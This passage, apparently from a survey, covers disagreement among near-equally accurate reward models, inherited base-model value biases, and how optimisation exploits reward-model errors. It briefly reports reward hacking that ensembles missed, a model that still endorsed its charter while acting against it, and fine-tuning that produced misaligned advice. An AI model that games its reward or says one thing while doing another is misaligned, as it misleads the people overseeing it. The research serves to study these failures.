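Accuracy limits the discrepancy on labelled pairs. If two models rank a pair differently, exactly one of them contradicts the label, so the number of conflicts cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. With a tolerance of ε on the error rate, this gives

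discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the reference model) + ε.

If a reward model contradicts 25% of the labels, another model that is only one percentage point less accurate could reverse 51% of its rankings on the labeled pairs. The labels don't limit how often the two models can disagree on unlabeled pairs.

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy in models that predict whether people will be arrested again. In a dataset from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, the best linear classifier was wrong about 32.7% of the training cases. Among linear classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%, though the bound allowed a discrepancy of up to 66%. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets, and it also varied between groups within a dataset. In COMPAS data on violent crime, the classifiers conflicted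 over 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Reward models could also conflict much more on some kinds of prompt than on others, so a developer should report ambiguity separately for, say, medical questions and jokes.

Both measures describe the worst case, so ambiguity can be high even among models that usually agree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 near-equal scoring systems to predict whether people released from Catalan prisons would return. Two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of the test cases, but all 78 agreed on only 70%.

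Singh and Castillo also prove how low average agreement can fall for given error rates. For five models that are each wrong 30% of the time, agreement is lowest when exactly one model is wrong on half of the cases and exactly two are wrong on the other half. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four conflict when one model is wrong and six when two are, so average agreement is 50%. The Catalan systems agreed far more than their own worst case because their errors overlapped, so part of their high agreement came from being wrong about the same people.

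A count of disputed pairs also treats a pair that only one model reverses the same as a pair that splits the models evenly. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes the conflict ratio, which is the share of models on the minority side of a case. If one model in 500 reverses a pair, the ratio is 0.002, and if half of them do, it is 0.5. The ratio is more informative than recording only whether any models disagree, but it depends on how often each kind of model appears in the collection. Adding 100 near-copies of one model can change the conflict ratio but barely affects the ambiguity.

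### Conflicts over probabilities

Two models can rank every pair the same way but assign different strengths to the preferences. To capture such differences, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines two models as conflicting over a case if their probabilities differ by at least a threshold δ. Ambiguity and discrepancy then count those conflicts instead of reversals. The paper also reports each case's viable prediction range, from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the set gives. In one of its examples, two classifiers have log-losses of 0.41 and 0.42 and give the same yes-or-no answers, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%.

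For reward models, this version matters when a developer uses penalised training, which responds to the size of the gaps between scores. If one model scores response A 0.2 above response B and another scores it 3 above, the predicted rates of choosing A are 55% and 95%. With τ = 1, training would multiply the odds of A over B by 1.2 under the first model and by 20 under the second.

When the loss is convex, Watson-Daniels and colleagues can calculate this kind of ambiguity exactly. For each case, they refit the model while forcing its predicted probability to differ from the reference by at least δ, then check whether the loss stays within the tolerance. Discrepancy is harder to calculate because a single model has to produce all the conflicts at once, which requires a search over combinations of cases. For linear classifiers with about 20 features, Marx and colleagues allowed six hours per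 dataset for each measure.

### Ways of finding the models

For small enough models, a computer can list the whole set of near-optimal models. *TreeFARMS*, the algorithm in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), finds every near-optimal decision tree with few branches. Methods that refit trees to random samples of the data found far fewer of them. Those methods also produced many duplicates, and most of their trees fell outside the set. Nobody can list the whole set for a language model.

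Developers can retrain any type of model with new random seeds, settings or samples of the data, and keep the models that are accurate enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared this method with full enumeration by TreeFARMS on a version of the COMPAS data. The 500 retrained trees had an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the more than two million trees that TreeFARMS found.

That encouraging result depended on variety among the models. Marx and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut on COMPAS data with 1,100 linear classifiers, and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the exact 44% and 17%. They had varied only the penalties on the weights, whereas Frohnapfel's group also varied the data. In a simulation where half the cases had random labels, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 trees on one dataset, and the trees behaved much alike even on those cases.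 Another 200 trees, each trained on its own random sample of 800 points from that dataset, came much closer to the true conflict ratios. The simulation used a generous tolerance of ten percentage points, which makes it easier to keep varied models.

It is unclear how well this carries over to neural networks. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* cites evidence that resampling the data may add little for deep networks beyond what new seeds provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models generalised better if their members came from separate pretraining runs than if only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Pretraining a large language model repeatedly is very expensive, so most developers can afford only the second, less varied kind of ensemble.

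Researchers can also measure disagreement among several output heads on one shared network, which takes far fewer resources than training separate models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained a reward model with two billion parameters, froze everything except its head and trained ten heads in parallel. This took about 9 GB of storage, against roughly 90 GB for ten separate models. But all ten heads use the same features, so they cannot reveal disagreements that arise because networks represent a response differently. The log-loss of a linear head is also convex, so heads trained to completion on the same data would normally give the same scores. The differences between them are probably due in large part to random starting weights and unfinished training.

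A developer can also search for a conflict directly. Adversarial weight perturbation starts from a trained network and adjusts its weights in whatever direction most quickly reverses its ranking of a chosen pair, stopping when the loss reaches its limit. This can expose conflicts that retraining would almost never produce, but it needs a separate search for each pair. It also tends to miss good models far from the starting point, so a pair it fails to reverse may still be disputed.

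Dropout produces near-equal models without retraining or searching. It switches off a random selection of a trained network's units, and each selection gives a slightly different model. The developer keeps the models whose loss stays within the tolerance. Producing thousands of models this way takes little more computation than evaluating them, but they are all variations on one network.

The number of models needed depends on what the developer wants to know. In experiments with fine-tuned language models, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* found that fairly small ensembles flagged nearly the same cases for human review as the average over a much larger collection. Finding a rare exception takes more models than estimating an average. If one training run in 100 reverses the ranking of a pair, ten independent runs have about a 10% chance of including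 such a model, while 500 have about a 99% chance.

### How data preparation changes the count

Developers also make choices about the data before training. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) study neighbouring datasets, which have the same size and differ in only a few records. Different ways of filling in missing values can produce two such datasets. When they predicted people's incomes, changing only the method of filling in missing values moved ambiguity from 14% to 24%.

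They also found that datasets whose classes overlapped more tended to have lower ambiguity. The rank correlations between overlap and ambiguity ranged from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression and from −0.01 to −0.41 for random forests. Earlier work had linked noisier data with more conflict.

The difference comes from how the tolerance is set. Ganesh and colleagues hold every dataset to the same maximum loss, because they think the standard for a good model should not change with the data processing. Suppose that maximum is 0.60. If the best model on one dataset has a loss of 0.55, its rivals' losses can be up to 0.05 higher. If noisier labels raise the best loss to 0.59, the margin shrinks to 0.01 and fewer rivals qualify. Measuring the tolerance from each dataset's own best model removes this effect.

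A fixed maximum loss could therefore be misleading for preference data. Careless labelling would raise every model's loss, so fewer models would fall under the maximum and more pairs would look settled, even though the raters had revealed less about what they wanted. A developer who compares two ways of cleaning a preference dataset should at least check whether ambiguity fell because the models agreed more or because fewer of them fell under the maximum.

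### Measuring disagreement between reward models

Classifiers give answers that a developer can compare directly, but reward models give scores whose level is arbitrary. Here are four invented reward models and their scores for three responses to one prompt:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted | 12 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Stretched | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
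| Reversed | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A's score ranges from 1 to 12 across the models, yet only the last model ranks the responses differently. The shifted model is equivalent to the original for any use that depends only on comparisons within a prompt. Best-of-n selection would pick the same response with the stretched model as with the original, and training would produce the same policy if the developer tripled τ.

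Banerjee and colleagues found that their ten heads' raw scores varied a lot. On each of four sets of test prompts, the variance of the scores for a single response averaged more than 4, so a typical head was about two points from the mean. They then subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's, which removes any constant that a head adds to both. These differences also varied substantially, and they concluded that the heads disagreed about more than a constant. That is correct, but the differences would also vary if the heads' scores differed only in scale. Their figures don't show how often two heads ranked a pair in opposite orders.

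A developer can measure disagreement between two models by counting the pairs of responses they rank in opposite orders. Adding a constant to a model's scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change this count. To measure the size of the disagreements, the developer first needs to put the models' scores on a common scale. For each prompt, they can subtract a model's average score over a fixed set of responses, then divide all of that model's scores by its typical gap between responses across the whole test set. Using a separate divisor for each prompt would make a trivial difference between two jokes look as large as a serious difference between two medical answers.

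If raters split 51 to 49 on a pair of responses, tiny changes in the fit can reverse which one the model prefers, and hardly anyone would mind. A developer can exclude these near-ties by counting a reversal only if both models favor their preferred response by more than some minimum margin. This matters because, in the simulation with random labels, the trees conflicted most over cases where neither answer was better supported.

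The choice of test responses may matter more than the choice of measure. Ganesh and colleagues select their sets of models by training loss but count conflicts on test data, because people feel the effects of an arbitrary choice only after deployment. For a reward model, that means counting conflicts on responses the policy may write, not only on held-out pairs.

Halpern and colleagues used a more suitable test for their calibrated ensembles, which they built to reflect differences between people. They took 50 held-out prompts, sampled 100 varied responses to each from a language model, and had every reward model rank the responses. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs two models order the same way minus the share they order differently. A correlation of 0.6 means that two models order 20% of the pairs differently. The same test would work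 for reward models that differ only because data are lacking, though a developer would have to repeat it as the policy changes.

Two reward models can differ in a way that matters even when their rankings are very highly correlated. One hundred responses make 4,950 pairs. If the models disagree only about which of the top two responses is better, they reverse just one of those pairs, but best-of-n selection gives the user a different answer. How often the models choose different winners is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of reversed pairs.

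### What the developer has to assume

A small ensemble understates disagreement, but finding every near-equal model would overstate it if the class were very flexible. If a class of reward models can give any score to any response, changing the score of a response that is absent from the dataset doesn't affect the loss, so every pair containing such a response is disputed. Nearly everything a policy writes is new, so ambiguity on its responses would be close to 100% however many comparisons the raters had made. A list of almost every pair would not help a developer decide what to ask people about.

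To get a useful map of settled and disputed pairs, the developer has to exclude some models that fit the data, and the map can depend heavily on which ones. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, the original 100 comparisons required only that the two weights add up to about 1, which left open whether a short accurate answer beats a long inaccurate one. If the developer assumes that length never makes an answer better, its weight cannot be positive, so the weight on accuracy must be at least 1 and the short accurate answer leads by at least one point. If the developer assumes only that accuracy never makes an answer worse, the same comparisons allow any lead from −1 upwards, and the pair remains disputed.

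Singh and Castillo made assumptions of this kind for their scoring systems. For instance, they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's predicted risk. They suggest that such requirements may help explain why their models agreed with one another more than those in earlier studies did.

Even when the class is fixed, measures that depend on how many models take each side also depend on how the models are weighted. TreeFARMS gives every tree in its list equal weight, while retraining gives more weight to trees that the training procedure returns often. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that, compared with the full list, retraining overstated the number of heavily contested cases on two datasets and understated it on a third. A conflict ratio therefore reflects a prior, which is a view held before seeing the data about how much each model should count.

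Data about old responses can support conclusions about new ones only with assumptions, so relying on them is not enough reason to reject a map. Assumptions can also make estimates much more accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a case where raters compare every pair among K responses the same number of times. A model that learns each pair separately uses only the labels for that pair, while a model that assumes one score per response can combine labels from all K − 1 pairs that include it. This makes the guaranteed limit on the largest error smaller by a factor of about √K, ignoring constants, or about 10 for 100 responses.

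This advantage exists only if the scores exist, and it applies to upper limits on the error, which may differ from the actual errors. A developer also can't use one score per response to score a response that nobody has compared without further assumptions, such as that accuracy counts equally in every answer. The developer can test at least some of these assumptions by having raters compare pairs for which an assumption makes a risky prediction, and can widen the class if the prediction fails.

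A more practical defence of retraining is that developers use a particular training procedure rather than picking a reward model at random from everything that fits. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that retraining tends to produce the models that would occur in practice. If 500 runs all rank a pair the same way, another run is unlikely to reverse the ranking. This agreement is good evidence that the choice of seed doesn't matter for that pair, but much weaker evidence that the raters' choices support the ranking, since every run might reward length just because it is easy to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues found cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent because all the members made similar errors.

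A developer can show how ambiguity depends on the model class by reporting it for several classes, such as models with a linear head, models with the whole network trainable, and models built on different pretrained networks. If even linear heads disagree about a pair, the developer has a strong reason to ask people about it. If the models agree until the pretrained network changes, their agreement probably comes more from that network than from the raters.

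### Removing disagreement

Some researchers try to make near-equal models agree. They start from an observation by Roth and others in 2023 that if two models differ substantially over a group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong there and can be improved. Pairwise reconciliation, which Haghighat and colleagues use to correct one of two conflicting models, builds on this observation. It shifts the less accurate model's predictions towards both the validation labels and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if that model's error falls.

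In tests with 25 models, the procedure reduced the share of conflicting predictions by more than 99% on two datasets, one about income and one from COMPAS. Accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.3% on the income data and falling by 0.7% on COMPAS. A measure of how far predictions lay from the outcomes of similar people improved by only 5% on the income data and 2% on COMPAS.

Reconciling reward models also requires labels for the cases where they conflict. A developer usually has no labels for the new responses a policy writes, so the corrections would have to come from older responses, which may differ in important ways. The reconciled models would then agree about the new responses, and the developer could no longer use their disagreement as a warning that nobody had judged those responses.

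Outlier correction, another method from the same work, could do more damage to preference data. It reverses training labels that strongly contradict the average prediction of the good models. Suppose most records favour longer answers, but in a few, raters chose a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one. If the models have learned to reward length, those few records will look like mistakes, although they are the only evidence that raters care about accuracy for its own sake.

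Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as test error, so that the people affected can help decide what to do in each case. They do not recommend a general rule for resolving conflicting predictions. Singh and Castillo use a rule suited to criminal justice, assigning each prisoner the lowest risk that any of their near-equal models predicts, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic scoring system, this raised test accuracy from about 65% to 71%, but it also raised the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17% to 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a needless refusal of parole against a new crime, and measuring how far the models agree does not answer that question.

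## What decides the cases the data leave open

A reward model scores every response it receives, including responses unlike any that raters compared. When the comparisons don't determine how responses rank, the ranking depends on the network that training started from and on which patterns are easy to learn.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss in small steps. When it trains a linear head on fixed features, for example, each step adds to the weights some combination of the recorded feature differences d. The weights therefore never move in a direction at right angles to all those differences. In the earlier case where accuracy and length always went together, if the head starts out scoring the long inaccurate answer two points above the short accurate one, that gap stays at two points throughout training unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

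The size of the features also matters. If all the weights in that example start at zero, the head ends up scoring the two answers equally. But if the network happens to represent length with numbers three times as large as those for accuracy, the weight on length grows three times as fast, and the long inaccurate answer ends up scoring 0.8 points higher, even though the raters' choices are the same.

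Most developers train the whole network, so the features change too and the outcome is harder to predict. How a model computes its score also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares reward models with a separate head to ones that use the language model's own probabilities as the score, as DPO does. Even with the same data, loss and language model, those without a separate head tend to generalise worse, which the paper attributes to their relying more on superficial cues.

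Some easily learned patterns appear in many reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, which chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases tested, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) found that five strong reward models still favoured length, flattery and overconfidence despite earlier work on those problems. Starting points, by contrast, differ between developers, so their influence is easier to measure.

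### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

A reward model is built from a language model, called its base model, which is often Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method called exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. In earlier work with ten reward models, the choice of base model, considered on its own, accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the models' token rankings differed. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model trained by the same developer on the same preference data gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

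To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). They had the same ten models (six based on Llama and four on Gemma) rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in varied wording.

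As answers to the positive prompts, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts, as expected if the ranks reflect something like values. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the group averages. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

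The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most to a policy. When the researchers scored every token the models' vocabularies share, the top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore preferred agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top ten still averaged more communion words than agency words.

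Results from a second dictionary, which covers moral concepts, were less clear. For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a moral preference.

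### Tracing the difference back

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. The pattern appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions and also in the pretrained versions.

They also treated the gap between the two language models as a reward function. As the formula for penalised training implies, some reward would turn Gemma into Llama, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities reveals it, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The raw ratio is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other gets a difference of 6.9, though neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the token's average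 probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. The junk token now scores about 0.000003, while a word with probabilities of 20% and 60% scores 0.44. To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score put all ten at the top of the list.

For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. No one built agency or communion into the measure, so this is good evidence that the contrast is among the larger differences between the two models' answers to that prompt. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

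### Training on identical preference data

The ten public reward models differ in size, developer and training method as well as base model. In the second half of their study, Christian and colleagues removed most of those differences by training their own reward models with the same settings and data. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the full vocabulary on the "greatest thing" prompt.

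In training on about 77,000 comparisons from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then the ranks settled with some gap remaining. Among the words that moved most as the gap narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision".

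They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source made little difference but the amount did, and they estimate that mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Other comparisons were less encouraging:

| Base models compared | Preference data | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 pairs, Skywork | Narrower, but still open |
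| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Narrowed further |
| Qwen and Llama | 77,000 pairs, Skywork | No narrower, perhaps wider |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with another developer's method | Over 630,000 pairs, mixed sources | Large |

Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. The last row needs some caution because that developer's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and may also preserve its leanings.

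These runs are much better evidence of inheritance than the survey of public models, but the researchers used only one prompt and small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They also trained with low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the network's weights can change, so ordinary training of every weight might erase more of the base model's influence. They did not match the models to within a stated loss, so the runs do not strictly show that "Love" and "Freedom" are a disputed pair in a particular Rashomon set. But the runs do show that a developer using the same training procedure and data can get either order of the two values by changing the base model.

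### From single words to full responses

People seldom ask a chatbot for a one-word answer, and preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses. A one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing is therefore far from what raters compared, so the starting point has an unusually large influence on its score. The effect is probably smaller for an ordinary paragraph of advice, because its score also depends on accuracy, length and tone, about which the data provide much more information.

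Christian and colleagues reply that earlier searches for high-scoring sequences of two, nine or more tokens gave qualitatively similar results. This helps a little, but a search for extreme sequences doesn't show how a reward model would rank two sensible answers.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) has more direct evidence. It gathered full responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models with different base models rank them. Reward models that shared a base model ranked responses from that model's family higher than the other reward models did. The difference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the study separated the reward models by training data. Inheritance from the base model therefore does affect how reward models rank full-length responses. The effect might come from familiar phrasing, though, rather than from values.

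A better test would use pairs of full answers that are equally accurate, long and polite but give different advice. For example, someone might ask whether to take a good job far from their family, and one answer might stress independence while the other stresses relationships. If Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with the same training data ranked such pairs differently, the single-word result would matter a great deal for how a chatbot advises people.

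### Evidence from other stages of training

Several experiments have examined the same question in language models that write responses. These experiments did not test reward models, but reward models start from the same pretrained networks.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as favouring a treatment described by its survival rate over the same treatment described by its death rate. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and changing the random seed had only a small effect. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models balance honesty and kindness, for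 example when a friend asks about a bad cake. Here too, the base model had a more lasting effect than the preference dataset or the training method.

Other results show that a model's values are not complete before fine-tuning begins. *where do llm values come from* followed one model, OLMo 3, through its training and found that the values it expressed changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a model that knows an answer abandons it because of a misleading cue, such as a suggestion from the user. The rate rose from 5.3% in the pretrained model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because fine-tuning can change two models a great deal and still leave a gap between them.

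In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created the different starting points themselves through midtraining, which continues pretraining on chosen documents before a model learns to act as an assistant. In their invented world, a dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew.

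When the two principles conflicted in testing, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning data were consistent with both principles, so the model's starting point determined which one it followed.

The researchers replaced just 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164) with cases that favoured the opposite principle. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the price model's from 92% to 46%. Yet the charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. Most conditions had only one training run, but the pattern held across several model sizes.

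Midtraining carried over only weakly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. It raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters.

### Good examples with bad effects elsewhere

The starting point can also determine where a lesson from fine-tuning spreads. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four language models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data. They then asked about settings where the same advice would be harmful, such as an app's records of its users. An AI judge rated the answers:

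| Fine-tuning examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Sharing research data and code | Personal privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. The damage was mostly confined to the matching topic, so broad safety tests barely detected it. Rewording the test questions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

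Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarities in how the network represented the research and privacy questions before fine-tuning. Because of these similarities, an update that changed its answers to one kind of question also changed its answers to the other. When the researchers pushed the representations of the training questions away from the test topic during fine-tuning, misaligned answers became less common in most settings.

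The remedy again depended more on relevance than on quantity. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help with privacy, but 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to roughly its original level. Similarly, 77,000 general comparisons may have left a gap between Llama and Gemma because very few of them required a choice between agency and communion. A smaller set of comparisons on that choice might have closed the gap much sooner.

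### Useful knowledge or arbitrary bias

A reward model could hardly work without being built on an already trained model. Pretraining text contains far more about what people care about than any preference dataset, and a network without it would have to learn what an insult is from a few thousand comparisons. *RewardBench 2* shows how much the starting model can help. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model built on the pretrained version of Llama 8B scored 64.9 on average, compared with 72.8 for the best one built on the instruction-tuned version. Reward models based on Qwen's 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model reached 71.6% on mathematics, ahead even of those based on a Llama model ten times larger, with skill that the preference data did not supply.

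The same example can also be used to argue that the inherited answer is arbitrary. A developer who chooses Qwen because it is good at mathematics also gets its strong lean towards communion, probably without knowing it. Being good at mathematics does not make a model a better judge of whether love matters more than freedom. And if Llama and Gemma had both learned human values accurately, they should agree more closely than they do. Elle found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models' opinions on controversial topics match those of several demographic groups poorly. This is a reason against trusting the defaults, although it does not show that pretraining caused the mismatch.

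If the disagreement came from gaps in small models' knowledge, it should shrink as the models grow. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with model size. This favours the view that the disagreement is arbitrary, but only weakly, because their score depends on the words' probabilities as well as their order. A larger model can produce a bigger gap than a smaller one that ranks the words identically, because it puts more probability on the top-ranked word.

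The direction of change during training is somewhat better evidence. Trained on the same comparisons, the Llama-based model moved towards communion and the Gemma-based model towards agency, as we would expect if the raters' preferences lay between the two starting points. If so, at least part of the original difference was a departure from what the raters wanted. This is less convincing because Qwen did not move in the same way, and the raters' choices may also be a poor guide to intended values.

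New human judgements would separate the two readings more directly. Researchers could train reward models in the same way from different base models, find pairs of full responses on which they disagree, and ask people who had no part in the original dataset which response they prefer. If the reward model from one base model predicted these choices well across many topics, that base model's defaults would contain information about human values. If none of the reward models did better than chance, the defaults would be arbitrary on those pairs.

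The answer will probably vary by topic. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on who is asked, so a better-informed base model should be more reliable. On love and freedom, people's views may differ by age, culture or circumstance. A base model could then match one group well and another badly, and a developer who picked it would in effect be choosing between those groups.

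## What policy optimisation does to reward model disagreement

A reward model's inherited defaults would do little harm if the policy kept writing the sort of responses that raters compared. But optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that no rater has judged. Reward models that agreed about the original responses then start to disagree about the new ones, except where they share the same mistakes.

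### How training finds overestimates

At each step of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses, so a kind of response that was rare at first can become common after a few hundred steps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, write the effect of one small step on any feature f of the responses as

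change in average f ≈ η · Cov(f, r),

where η is the step size and the covariance with the reward r compares responses to the same prompt. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a bulleted list, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the average lead in score of responses with a list, where p is the share that have one. With a fixed lead, a step has more than three times as much effect when half the responses contain lists as when 8% do. The formula contains only the score, so lists spread equally fast whether they help readers or the reward model merely overrates them.

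Overrating is also most common among responses with high scores. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, familiar responses with a score of 3 have an average quality of 2.4. Unfamiliar responses with the same score have an average quality of only 0.6, so the reward model overrates them by 2.4 points on average. Yet scores above 3 are about 25 times as common among unfamiliar responses as among familiar ones.

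Now suppose that only 1% of the policy's responses are unfamiliar. The formula for penalised training multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/τ). This raises the share of unfamiliar responses to 6% if τ = 1 and to 95% if τ = 0.5. In the second case, their average score is 10, of which 8 points are error. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. In the runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, when the reward changed, policies moved at most a quarter as much as the formula implies.

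Best-of-n selection is milder because the responses still come from the original policy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if the reward model's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, its expected overestimate of the selected response is at most √(2v log n), apart from a constant for each prompt, where v measures the spread of the errors. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises this limit by only 41%.

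### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In the founding experiment on this question, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, again changing only the seed, to produce 25 reward models per task at each size.

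Two tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from an assistant. The third task was to write factually consistent summaries of news articles, and its reward models learned from labels on single examples. For the two comparison tasks, a small training penalty pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero to make different models' scores comparable.

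On held-out data, the models were almost equally good. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for assistant replies and 91.3% for the factual task, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points across the 25 models. They differed much more when they had to pick a winner. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same response:

| Candidates | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Replies, same pretraining seed | Replies, different pretraining seeds |
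|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 candidates was best more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Agreement is bound to fall somewhat as the number of candidates grows, because there are more near-ties at the top. But the difference between the columns shows that the pretraining seed mattered, even though it barely affected accuracy.

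The models also disagreed about how much selection had improved the responses. With 64 candidate summaries, the winner's average gain was 2.21 points when scored by the model that chose it, 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different ones. Scoring with a differently pretrained model therefore reduced the apparent gain by about a quarter. The reduction was almost the same proportion with only two candidates, so adding candidates increased the gain confirmed by differently pretrained models and the unconfirmed remainder at about the same rate. Even the confirmed gain may include errors that all the models share.

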